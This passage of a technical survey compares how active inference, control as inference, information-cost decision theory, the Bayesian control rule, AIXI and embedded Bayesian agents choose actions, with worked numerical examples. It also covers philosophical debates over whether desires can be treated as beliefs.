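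In the T-maze, an agent that fixes both actions at the start finds cheese only half the time with the plan "Cue, then Right", because the signal can't change its second action. Counting the information once gives this plan a score of 1.561 + 2.254 = 3.815, against 4.508 for any plan that begins with an arm. The difference is still only the 0.693 for information, and the cue's probability is still 0.5. Looking a step further ahead gains the agent nothing, because its plans don't use the information from the signal.

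Sophisticated inference, a later version of the theory, corrects this. For each action, the agent considers what it would believe after every possible observation and which next action would then have the lowest expected free energy. In the T-maze, it expects to go where the signal points, so visiting the cue has a total score of 1.561 + 0.254 = 1.815. The cue's advantage over an arm grows from 0.693 to 2.693, and most of it now comes from cheese. In POMDP terms, the agent now works out a policy instead of comparing plans.

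Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under the conditions above, sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. They expect it to do far better than the standard procedure on most tasks where the aim is reward. However, the published version of the algorithm usually approximates inference to save computation, so the guarantee applies to an idealised agent.

The proof shows that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference. This follows directly from assuming that the agent's preferences give all their weight to the most rewarding states. Experiments are needed to determine whether the limiting case or the general theory describes people better.

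Both versions also need much more computation as plans get longer, because the number of possible plans grows quickly. With four actions, each further step multiplies the number by four, so there are 64 possible plans of three steps and 256 of four. Da Costa and colleagues describe several ways of reducing the work. For example, an agent can stop evaluating a plan once its running total is much worse than the best score found so far, or plan in broad stages and leave the details to a lower level.

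### Agents that have to learn

The T-maze agent knows from the start what its actions do. An agent that has to learn this needs a further reason to explore, so many versions of expected free energy subtract a novelty term. This term is the information a plan is expected to provide about the model itself, such as how actions change states. Two simulation studies from 2025 tested agents of this kind.

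*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) examines whether an agent can plan without knowing what it has just done. In active inference's account of movement, the brain predicts sensations and reflexes carry out the movements, so many models give the agent no record of its own actions. Such an agent must infer from its observations which plan it has been following. It assigns higher probability to plans that explain the past well, as measured by variational free energy, and to plans with low expected free energy for the future.

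The researchers compared ten agents of this kind with ten that knew their past actions. Each agent's goal was to reach the left arm of a T-maze in four-step episodes. It could observe its position but had to learn the effects of its moves. The agents that knew their actions all failed in the first six episodes, but from episode 33 all ten reached the goal almost every time. The agents that didn't know their actions reached the same success rate from episode 36 and made a few more mistakes overall.

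In a three-by-three grid, where six of the 256 plans led to the goal, all the agents of each kind first succeeded in episode 37 or 38. Success rates then fell below 50% in some episodes, most sharply for the agents that didn't know their actions, before recovering to above 60% for most of the remaining episodes. Knowing one's past actions therefore seems to matter little in these tasks. But these were easy tests, because an agent that can see its position, and whose moves always have the same effect, can largely infer what it did from where it ended up.

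On the grid, expected free energy scores didn't clearly separate the plans that reached the goal from those that didn't, even late in training, and some bad plans became more probable than good ones.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) used the same kind of grid to study how a modeller should specify preferences. They compared hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square, with soft ones, which spread it more evenly according to distance from the goal. They also compared shaped preferences, which gave the agent a different target at each step to lead it along a path, with unshaped ones, which specified only the final goal. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes. None of the agents knew its past actions.

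With hard, shaped preferences, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped preferences, they learned more slowly and some agents occasionally failed even after the main learning phase, which ended at about episode 17. Without shaping, performance improved at first, dropped sharply at around episode 50, and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. In the unshaped case, soft preferences did slightly better than hard ones. The agents were at the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones, apparently counting every step. (An agent needs four moves to get there, so in a five-step episode the most it could achieve is 20%.)

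The shaped agents succeeded but learned less about the grid. They settled on one route, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this. The shaped agents may also have had little planning left to do, since they received a target for every step.

The unshaped agents often ranked failing plans above successful ones, but many still reached the goal. The rule that adds up the probabilities of plans with the same first action helped them. All six good plans begin by moving right or down, so their combined probability could exceed that of a single bad plan that ranked above each of them. Success in a task is therefore only weak evidence that the expected free energies were correct.

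### Where the score comes from

Under Friston's free energy principle, everything an agent does minimises variational free energy. Expected free energy is a different quantity, so its place in the theory needs a justification. Modellers usually introduce it as a prior. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), planning emerges when one places priors over paths that minimise expected free energy. Torresan and colleagues call this one of the theory's key moves, and *Active inference for action-unaware agents* calls it a design choice. Once the prior is in place, minimising variational free energy produces the usual probabilities for plans, but this doesn't explain why an agent should have that prior.

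Beren Millidge and colleagues object, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), that the score does not follow from variational free energy. A comparison of formulas shows where the difficulty lies. Let p̃(o, s) be a version of the agent's model in which observations have their preferred probabilities, so that p̃(o, s) = q(s | o) C(o). The most direct way to extend variational free energy into the future is to ask how much of it the agent should expect to have after it has seen the next observation and updated its belief:

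Σ q(o, s) ln [q(s | o) / p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy puts the belief from before the observation in the numerator instead:

Σ q(o, s) ln [q(s) / p̃(o, s)]

The first expression reduces to minus the expected log preference. The second is lower by the expected information gain. In the T-maze, the first equals 2.254 for all three actions, so an agent using it has no reason to visit the cue. The agent seeks information only if we use the earlier belief, and minimising variational free energy doesn't require us to do that.

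In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues try to derive the score from physics instead. Within their single random process of agent and environment, they assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does. They argue that this holds for people because people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. Leaving aside what has already happened, it follows that

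P(s) = P(s | a) P(a)

Here s is a whole history of the environment and a is the course of action that goes with it. Rearranging gives −ln P(a) = ln P(s | a) − ln P(s). If we read P(s | a) as the agent's prediction and P(s) as its preference, the average of this difference over the histories that could accompany a is the expected free energy of a. More probable courses of action therefore have lower expected free energy.

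The derivation is valid, but its conclusion depends partly on what it calls a preference. P(s) is the probability of what will happen, given how the agent tends to behave. On this reading, a man who keeps falling off his bicycle has a preference for falling off. The assumption also removes ambiguity, at least if the possibilities are discrete, because if the environment's history fixes the agent's observations, knowing that history leaves no uncertainty about them. Ambiguity returns when the agent has a coarser model of the world, as any real agent does, but the simple identity then no longer guarantees the result.

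De Vries and colleagues instead keep variational free energy as the only quantity to minimise, and add a prior for preferred states and several "epistemic priors" to the generative model. The epistemic priors favour plans that leave future states open, states that produce clear observations, and observations that would teach the agent about its model. Minimising variational free energy on this enlarged model then minimises the sum of the plans' average expected free energy and a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from its original model.

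The proof works because the logarithms of the epistemic priors supply exactly the missing terms. For example, the prior that favours clear observations is exp(−H[q(o | s)]), and minus its logarithm is the entropy that makes up the ambiguity. These priors are unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the inference is supposed to find, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that computing and updating them is not straightforward, and their 2025 paper contains no simulations.

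Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a later paper also titled *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested the method in a T-maze, in a maze with random transitions, and in a larger grid where the agent has to find a key to open a door. They report that the epistemic priors made the agents seek information. In the maze with random transitions, agents that inferred a policy did better than agents that followed fixed plans. These results are evidence that the method works, but they leave Millidge and colleagues' objection largely unanswered, because the agents seek information only after someone has chosen priors that reward it.

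## How do other Bayesian theories choose actions?

Active inference builds an agent's goals into its predictions. In most other Bayesian theories of choice, the model describes the world as it is, and the goals come separately, from a reward or an expert to copy. These theories still have to represent the agent's own actions in the model, and their best-known faults come from how they do it.

### Control as inference

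In control as inference, the modeller adds a variable, O, that equals 1 when a step is optimal. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought together earlier work by Emanuel Todorov, Marc Toussaint and others in one framework, where the probability of optimality grows exponentially with the reward r:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

The modeller then supposes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent took. (A reward above zero would give a probability above 1, so Levine subtracts the largest possible reward from all of them, which doesn't affect the choice.)

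This works well in a world without chance, where the probability of each course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one route across a building has a total reward of −1 and the only other route −2, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. To avoid listing every route, the agent can work backwards from the last step, much as in backward induction. It gives each state the value

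V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum is over actions, and Q(s, a) is the reward for an action plus the value of the state it leads to. When one action is much better than the others, V is close to the Q of that action, so the formula acts as a soft version of taking the maximum.

### Inferring good luck

Suppose a safe act gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.2, so an agent that maximises expected reward will choose the safe act.

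If we subtract the largest reward, 3, from each reward, the safe act's probability of optimality is exp(−2) = 0.135. The gamble's is 0.3 × exp(0) + 0.7 × exp(−4) = 0.313. If the two acts were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the gamble is 0.313 / (0.313 + 0.135) = 0.70.

Bayes' rule is applied correctly here, but it is used to infer what a successful agent probably did, which is the wrong question for choosing an action. Successful gamblers have usually been lucky, so given the gamble and the success, the probability of having won the 3 is 0.96, although the actual probability of winning it is 0.3. Levine describes such an agent as assuming that it has some control over the dynamics of the world, and he warns that the resulting policies can be disastrous.

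Scaling up the rewards makes the problem worse. Modellers often divide the rewards by a number called the temperature, and lower it to make an agent choose less randomly. At a temperature of 0.5, plain conditioning raises the probability of the gamble from 0.70 to 0.94, because the exponential gives even more weight to the best outcome.

Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that inference can change the agent's policy but not its luck. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its own choices. In a single step, this gives each act a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the gamble gets

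exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + exp(1)) = 0.31

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 now reduces this to 0.17, as it should. Levine shows that the remedy is a form of variational inference, in which the agent finds the distribution closest to the posterior among those that keep the world's real odds. But the modeller has to impose that restriction, because it doesn't follow from writing down a model and conditioning on success.

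The remaining 31% comes from the entropy term, not from ignorance, since the agent knows the odds exactly. Always playing safe scores 1, while gambling 31% of the time scores 1.37 (0.75 in expected reward plus 0.62 in entropy). While an agent is still learning, such randomness can help it try new things, but it doesn't direct the agent towards what it has yet to learn.

### Comparison with expected free energy

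In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues wrote the two theories in the same notation and found that they differ mainly in how the goal enters the model. Control as inference keeps the model of the world accurate and adds an optimality variable to represent the goal. Active inference changes the model itself so that it assigns high probability to preferred observations.

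This affects how the agents explore. Active inference's score, the expected free energy, is lower for plans that should bring information, and the agent favours plans with lower scores. Control as inference has no term for information gain, although its score for a partially observable world does penalise states that give unclear observations. Suppose an agent can read either of two signs, equally legible and equally pleasant, and already knows what one of them says. Control as inference gives reading each sign a probability of 0.5. If the other sign would answer a question with two equally likely answers, active inference gives reading it an advantage of 0.693 nats and a probability of two thirds.

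The same difference affects the gamble. In Da Costa and colleagues' version for fully observed states, the expected free energy is the KL divergence from the predicted states to the preferred ones. With log preferences equal to the rewards, it is 2.14 for the safe act and 2.33 for the gamble, so the agent gambles with probability 0.45. The gamble is more probable than under Levine's remedy because its result is uncertain and the agent gets credit for finding it out. As in the T-maze, this credit depends on what the modeller counts as a hidden state. If the result were treated as noise, the probability would return to 0.31.

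Some researchers regard the theories as variants of one approach. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with partial observations, and *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of control as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues show that active inference and control as inference coincide in a fully observed world if active inference encodes preferences in the likelihood instead of the prior. Theories that share a mathematical form can still produce different behaviour, as the signs and the gamble show.

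### The cost of leaving a default

The entropy term in Levine's remedy has another interpretation. An agent with limited time or memory can't work out the best act from scratch on every occasion, so it begins with a default policy, such as a habit, and pays a cost for departing from it. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a decision theory of this kind in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) and in a 2013 paper on the costs of processing information. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

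Σ π(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the default policy and U(a) is the expected utility of an act. The KL divergence measures how much information the agent must process to depart from the default, and 1/β is the price of each nat. The solution is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(β U(a))

With an even default and β = 1, this gives the gamble the same probability as before, 0.31. A habitual gambler might instead have a default of 0.9 for the gamble. Always playing safe would raise this agent's expected utility from 0.28 to 1, a gain of 0.72, but would require 2.30 nats. At a penalty of 1 per nat, the penalty outweighs the gain, and the agent still gambles 80% of the time. If the penalty falls to 0.2 per nat, perhaps because the agent has longer to think, the probability of the gamble falls to 0.14.

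The theory therefore explains a poor choice without assuming that the agent has false beliefs or odd desires. Millidge, Seth and colleagues' comparison includes the same penalty, called "action divergence", both in control as inference and in the version of active inference where the agent chooses a policy instead of a plan.

An uneven default also makes desires harder to infer from behaviour. A person who gambles 80% of the time might have a strong habit of gambling but prefer the safe act, or have no habit and value the gamble 1.4 units above the safe act. The formula predicts the same choices in either case. Levine makes the same point mathematically, noting that a modeller can always absorb an uneven default into the reward. An observer could separate the two explanations by changing β, which controls how strongly rewards move choices away from the default. Giving the person more time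 might do this, but the observer would need independent reason to think the extra time changed β and not the default.

### Copying an expert without copying her knowledge

Suppose an engineer has to build a robot for an environment she doesn't know. She has a list of the possible environments and, for each, an expert policy that would work well there. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, asked how to combine the policies so that the robot's behaviour has the smallest average KL divergence from that of the right expert. Their answer is the Bayesian control rule:

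P(a | history) = Σ P(a | m, history) P(m | history)

The sum is over the environments m on the list. To follow the rule, the robot draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, does what the expert for that environment would do, observes the result, and repeats. This procedure is called Thompson sampling.

After an action a and an observation o, the robot multiplies the probability of each environment m by P(o | m, history, a), the probability of the observation in that environment, and rescales. It ignores the probability that the expert for m would have chosen a. Ortega and Braun compare the robot to a statistician who draws an imaginary data point from her own model. She shouldn't count the point as new evidence about the world, but if she passes it to a real process that responds to it, she can learn from the response.

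*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong if the agent forgets this. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and an agent learns a model of her behaviour. The agent can use this model well as a spectator. When the expert reaches for box 1, the agent should conclude that the prize is there.

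The agent then has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. Its model gives each box a probability of 0.5, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

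The solution comes from the mathematics of causation. Observing that someone opened box 1 is different from making it the case that box 1 is open, which is called an intervention and written do(a). An intervention cuts the link between an action and its usual causes. Here the usual cause was the expert's knowledge of where the prize was, and the agent lacks that knowledge. So

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened by the expert) = 1

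P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 0.5

The agent can learn from what its actions cause, but not from the fact that it took them. To apply this rule, it needs to know what causes what, as well as how often things occur together. If someone placed the prize after seeing which box the agent chose, the choice could be excellent evidence about the prize, and the causal calculation would take that into account.

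### How a failure can raise confidence

Seeing a frog would quickly correct the agent's delusion about the boxes, but in a noisier problem the delusion can last. Ortega and colleagues used five slot machine arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their model came from an expert who pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitating agent did not know which arm was best.

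If the agent treats its own pull of an arm as evidence, the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by only a factor of 3, because a poor arm is three times as likely as the best arm to pay nothing. The odds therefore double overall, so the agent becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls it, even when it loses.

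In one 20-round run, the agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times for a total of five payouts and never tried the best arm. In another, it pulled a different poor arm fourteen times. It found the best arm in the third run. When Ortega and colleagues treated past actions as interventions, a losing pull simply cut the odds to a third. The agent then tried more arms, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best one. Three runs are more an illustration than a test, but the same arithmetic would mislead any agent that updated as the first one did.

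The mistake does less harm if the agent's observations reveal what the expert knew. A driver who can see the whole road can imitate another driver's steering without knowing much else about her. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on an action and intervening give the same prediction when the agent can observe what the expert knew. They also warn of self-delusion in language models, which can occur when a model treats its own output as if someone else had written it.

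Conditioning on a goal can cause the same problem, because the agent chooses the goal. In the earlier gamble, suppose the result is already fixed and sealed in an envelope. An agent that conditions on gambling and succeeding treats its own goal as evidence about the result, so it believes with probability 0.96 that the envelope contains the 3.

### What the Bayesian control rule leaves out

An agent that copies experts will not look for information that the experts didn't need. In the T-maze from the previous section, the expert for mazes with cheese on the left goes left, the expert for mazes with cheese on the right goes right, and neither visits the cue. An agent following the Bayesian control rule therefore goes straight into an arm, where it finds the cheese only half the time.

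The rule does explore in a different way. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) describes it as a probability matching method that implicitly trades off exploring and exploiting. While the agent is uncertain, it acts on several hypotheses, and as evidence accumulates it settles on one. Ortega and Braun prove that it converges on the right expert's policy under certain conditions. Convergence is difficult when two hypotheses make the same predictions wherever the agent's current policy takes it. To tell them apart, the agent has to follow another policy until it reaches a place where they differ, and it doesn't know in advance how long that will take. The guarantee also requires that chance variation in the evidence stay within bounds.

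### AIXI, the limiting case

An agent could instead plan over all its hypotheses at once and choose the actions with the highest expected reward across them. Like the expected utility agent that planned both steps in the T-maze, it would visit the cue to help it get the cheese. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, applies this idea to every environment that a computer program could describe.

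AIXI starts with a prior for each environment ν of

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the probability. AIXI predicts by averaging over all the environments, updates their weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that maximises its expected reward over an unlimited future.

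*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews why AIXI is an attractive ideal. If the agent gives the true environment any positive weight, its predictions converge to the truth, even if the environment keeps changing. Its total prediction error has an upper limit that grows with the length of the true environment's program, so it learns a simple environment quickly. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, so choosing a language means choosing a prior. No computer can run AIXI, so real agents could only approximate it.

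AIXI avoids the delusion about the boxes because it treats its own actions as inputs to each possible environment, never as evidence. But this places the agent outside the world it is reasoning about, which causes trouble when that world contains other agents like it. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program could approach from below, and no such program could produce AIXI's own behaviour. A world with a second AIXI in it therefore has zero prior probability, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

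This is called the grain of truth problem, because an agent's beliefs must contain at least a grain of the truth. Adding the missing agent to the list isn't enough to solve it. If Anna adds Ben's policy to her hypotheses, her own best policy may change, so Ben must revise his hypotheses, which may change his policy in turn. In 2015 and 2016, researchers got around this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. Agents that use one can assign positive probability to worlds that contain the other agents.

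### Agents that predict themselves

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It has beliefs about its own policy as well as the environment, and uses them to avoid planning into the unlimited future. It predicts how it will behave from the next step on and picks the best current action given that prediction. As it learns from its past actions, it comes to predict that it will keep choosing actions this way, so its predictions include more of the benefits of planning. Under further assumptions, its behaviour approaches AIXI's. But its beliefs about itself and the environment remain separate. Its actions change only its beliefs about itself, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment.

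Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded Bayesian agents that have hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which specifies both how the agent will act and how everything else will respond. When such an agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, so its own choice can be evidence about the world.

A prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents shows how an agent's beliefs about its twin can change its choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent treats its twin's choice as fixed, defecting always gives a higher payoff. If it expects the twin to match its choice with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it should cooperate. An agent that reasons this way follows evidential decision theory, and would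 leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

Agents needn't be exact copies for this to matter. Two animals may share genes, and two programs may have started from the same model or found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior which favours short programs always leads the agent to expect some resemblance between its own policy and its surroundings, because a universe that reuses its parts takes less code to describe. They also prove the existence of a predictor that reasons consistently about programs that use it, which provides the grain of truth these agents need. Like AIXI, this predictor is an ideal and not a practical program.

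An embedded agent can learn from its own actions, despite the advice never to do so, because its model describes its own behaviour. The link between its choice and its twin's therefore still holds when it chooses. The agent with the boxes had borrowed its model from an expert, so the link between choice and prize no longer held once it chose for itself.

The protection is incomplete, though. Suppose an embedded agent thinks it is equally likely to be an agent that always opens the box with the prize or one that chooses at random. If it then opens box 1, its probability that the prize is there rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it is choosing at random, this is a milder form of the earlier delusion. Looking inside the box will correct it, and the convergence theorem guarantees accurate predictions in the long run if the agent's prior gives the real universe some weight. But the guarantee covers only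 the actions the agent takes, so an agent that wrongly expects cooperation to end badly may never cooperate and may never discover its mistake.

Meulemans and colleagues note that the mathematics also allows an agent with the same hypotheses to plan causally, by updating on its observations but not on the actions it is considering. They prefer the evidential version, in which the agent updates on both, because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because today's large predictive models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist would object, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent's choice can't change its twin's choice.

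| Theory | Goal | How it explores | What it assumes about its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Preferred outcomes, as a probability distribution | Seeks information about hidden states | It can predict what each plan would bring; some versions infer their past actions from observations |
| Control as inference, plain conditioning | Being optimal, given rewards | At random | They come with good luck |
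| Control as inference, fixed dynamics | Reward plus entropy | At random | They affect the world only through its real odds |
| Information-cost decision theory | Utility minus the cost of leaving a default | By keeping some of the default's variety | They start from a default policy |
| Bayesian control rule | Behaving like the right expert | Acts on hypotheses drawn from its beliefs | They are interventions, and not evidence |
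| AIXI | Total future reward | Seeks information when it should bring reward | They are inputs from outside the world |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Total future reward | Seek information when it should bring reward | They are part of the world, and evidence about it |

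## Can a goal be a kind of belief?

Active inference represents both what an agent expects and what it wants as probabilities. Ordinarily, we think a belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. In Anscombe's example, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match it, the detective should correct the list.

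The two lists might contain the same words, so the direction of fit depends on how someone uses a list. It also depended on how the agent in the hot room used its forecast. The agent revised an imprecise forecast to match the thermometer, as it would a belief, but opened the window to make a precise one come true, as it would to satisfy a desire.

The strongest claim, and the one in serious dispute, is that desires are beliefs too firm to give way to evidence. A weaker claim is that the brain encodes desires in the same format as beliefs but uses them differently, much as an architect's drawing of a planned house can look like a surveyor's drawing of an existing one. The weakest is that an observer can describe desires as beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues' formula for turning any reward function into a probability distribution is enough to establish this last claim, but it doesn't show what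 is inside the agent.

### The dark room

An agent that only wants to keep its surprisal low should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it is hard to predict. In 2012 Friston, Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark replied that surprisal depends on the agent's model. People expect to eat, keep warm and look around, so a long stay in a dark room would have very high surprisal for them.

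Suppose an agent's model gives a full stomach a probability of 0.95 and an empty one 0.05. In the dark room, the agent perfectly predicts what it sees, so sight adds no surprisal, but once it is hungry, its empty stomach adds −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats. Outside, the sights are less predictable and add 1.5 nats, but the agent can find food and eat, and a full stomach adds only −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats. Leaving the room therefore reduces total surprisal from 3.0 to 1.55 nats.

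If the model instead gives the two states of the stomach 0.5 each, staying hungry in the room has a surprisal of 0.69 and leaving has one of 2.19, so the agent stays and starves. Both agents minimise surprisal, and only the prior explains why one of them goes out to eat. Critics therefore object that the reply relies on the theorist to put the goals into the prior. Sun and Firestone, who revived the problem in 2020, argued that such replies could make the theory untestable, presumably because a theorist can always find a prior that makes the observed behaviour unsurprising. Modelling practice gives this complaint some support. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify an agent's preferences, and in standard reinforcement learning tasks they commonly treat the task's reward as the observation the agent desires.

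Defenders usually answer that evolution supplied the priors. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, guesses in an interview with Filan (*Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*) that evolution fixed priors only for a few simple things, such as body temperature, and that the brain learns the rest. Someone who has to keep warm learns to expect to be wearing a sweater outside on a cold day, and this expectation leads her to pick one up on the way out.

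This is a plausible account of where goals come from, but a reinforcement learning theorist can equally well suppose that evolution supplied a reward function. Kulveit also regrets the term "fixed prior", because "prior" normally means something a bit different. If her prior were an ordinary belief, a person whose temperature kept falling would gradually come to expect to be cold, but this doesn't happen.

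In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent minimising expected free energy will leave the dark room out of curiosity, because what it learns outside will help it predict better later, even if its prediction errors rise for a while. Sun and Firestone had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't seem to improve their later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain those cases in detail, but say the free energy principle is a framework for producing testable hypotheses and not itself a hypothesis.

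They also say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, although Millidge himself disputed this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* the same year. An agent's curiosity also runs out once it has learned all it can about its surroundings, because no plan then offers it any information. After that, only its preferences can keep it out of the dark room.

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, concludes that the problem is serious. He thinks the solutions based on predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute. In his view, the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures.

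### Lewis's argument

Humeans, named after David Hume, hold that action requires both beliefs and desires, and that desires don't reduce to beliefs. In "Desire as Belief" (1988), the philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to attack an opposing view that desiring something is the same as believing it would be good. To illustrate his argument, suppose a woman is wondering about a party, and we measure how much she values its taking place on a scale from 0 to 1.

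1. If desires are beliefs about what is good, the value of the party is her credence that it would be good. This has to hold whatever else she believes.
2. So if she learns that the party will take place, its value becomes her credence that it would be good, given that it takes place.
3. But learning that it will take place shouldn't change its value. The value is an average over the ways the party might turn out, weighted by how probable each is if it goes ahead, and the news leaves those weights alone.
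4. Her credence that the party would be good must therefore be the same with or without the assumption that it takes place. In other words, the two propositions must be independent.
5. Ordinary evidence can destroy that independence, so the view can't hold for every set of beliefs she might reasonably have.

Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the party will take place and, independently, 0.5 that it would be good. She then learns that the hosts will cancel it unless it would be good. This rules out a bad party taking place, so three equally likely possibilities remain. Her credence that the party would be good is now 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that it takes place is 1. The view implies both that she values the party at 2/3 and that she values it at 1.

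One can avoid the conclusion by revising the view so that the value of the party is the credence that it would be good, given that it takes place. One can also reject step 3, which relies on evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, learning that one has performed an act can change the act's value, because the act may be evidence about things it doesn't cause, as in the Newcomb problem.

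The proof doesn't apply directly to active inference, where a preference is a probability that something will be observed, not a belief that it would be good. But step 3 is still a problem for the view that wanting an outcome is the same as expecting it. Learning that the outcome will happen raises the expectation to 1, so on this view it should also raise the desire to its maximum, however little the agent wanted the outcome before. An agent can avoid the problem by storing its prior preferences separately and not updating them on such news, but then its preferences aren't credences in Lewis's sense, even though they are probabilities.

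In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein used a related idea of Lewis's, that "any values can go with any credences". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum summarise his argument in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024). Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is what makes a woman drink. It has to resist revision, or a long spell of thirst would count as evidence against it and she would stop trying to drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to revise it. One could write exceptions into the prediction, but the list would be practically endless. A Humean can say that her beliefs stay responsive to evidence while her desires change.

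The example works against a theory that builds the action into the prior. It is less of a problem for a theory in which the agent has preferences over outcomes, because the agent only has to learn that drinking this water leads to illness. Its preferences about thirst and illness can stay the same.

### One state or two?

Clark argued in 2020 that the brain needs only one kind of state. Junker and colleagues report that, in his account, a person who wants something predicts that she already has it, then acts to remove the resulting error. The desire is stronger when the prediction is more precise. Clark still talks about desires, but he doesn't regard them as a separate kind of mental state. In *Controlled optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark also denied any essential difference between desires and predictions. Friston has called the resulting picture of the mind, which has no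 separate goals or rewards, a "desert landscape".

Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at once. A woman reaching for a mug has to represent where her hand is as well as where she wants it to be. In these models, the brain avoids this problem by discounting the limb's sensations during the movement. Yet people can monitor a reach as they make it and correct it when something unexpectedly disturbs it. A defender could reply that the brain discounts sensations from the muscles but still relies on vision. But then the brain has two states, an accurate estimate of where the hand is and a separate prediction of where it should be.

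Yon and colleagues also point out that people with drug addictions can feel compelled to take substances they don't expect to find rewarding, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases show that people can be motivated to do something without expecting to enjoy it or expecting it to have an effect. Motivation could still be a prediction, since an addict could confidently predict both that he will take the drug and that he won't enjoy it. But anyone who argues this has to explain why only the first prediction moves him to act. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others, which raises the question of what sets the priorities.

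Junker and colleagues think both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. In the earlier models, an agent has an optimistic prior, such as a firm prediction of a full stomach, and acts to make it true. In the models that use expected free energy, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent stores its beliefs about how the world works separately from its prior preferences. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to blue but finds only blue when it explores its environment. It now correctly expects to see blue everywhere, and it still prefers red. Its preferences guide its choice of plans and don't change when its beliefs do, so Junker and colleagues call it a Humean creature.

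Storing the preferences separately isn't enough if the agent updates them in the same way as its beliefs. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of nine sightings of red and one of blue, which gives red a preference of 0.9. After 90 sightings of blue, the preference for red is 9/100 = 0.09, so the agent prefers blue. In 2021 Noor Sajid and others simulated agents that learn their preferences from what they observe most often. Agents that met obstacles more often than the goal came to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a diner who picks dishes at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he must enjoy spaghetti. They argue that an agent that can want one thing and expect another needs a separate rule for learning preferences, probably not a Bayesian one.

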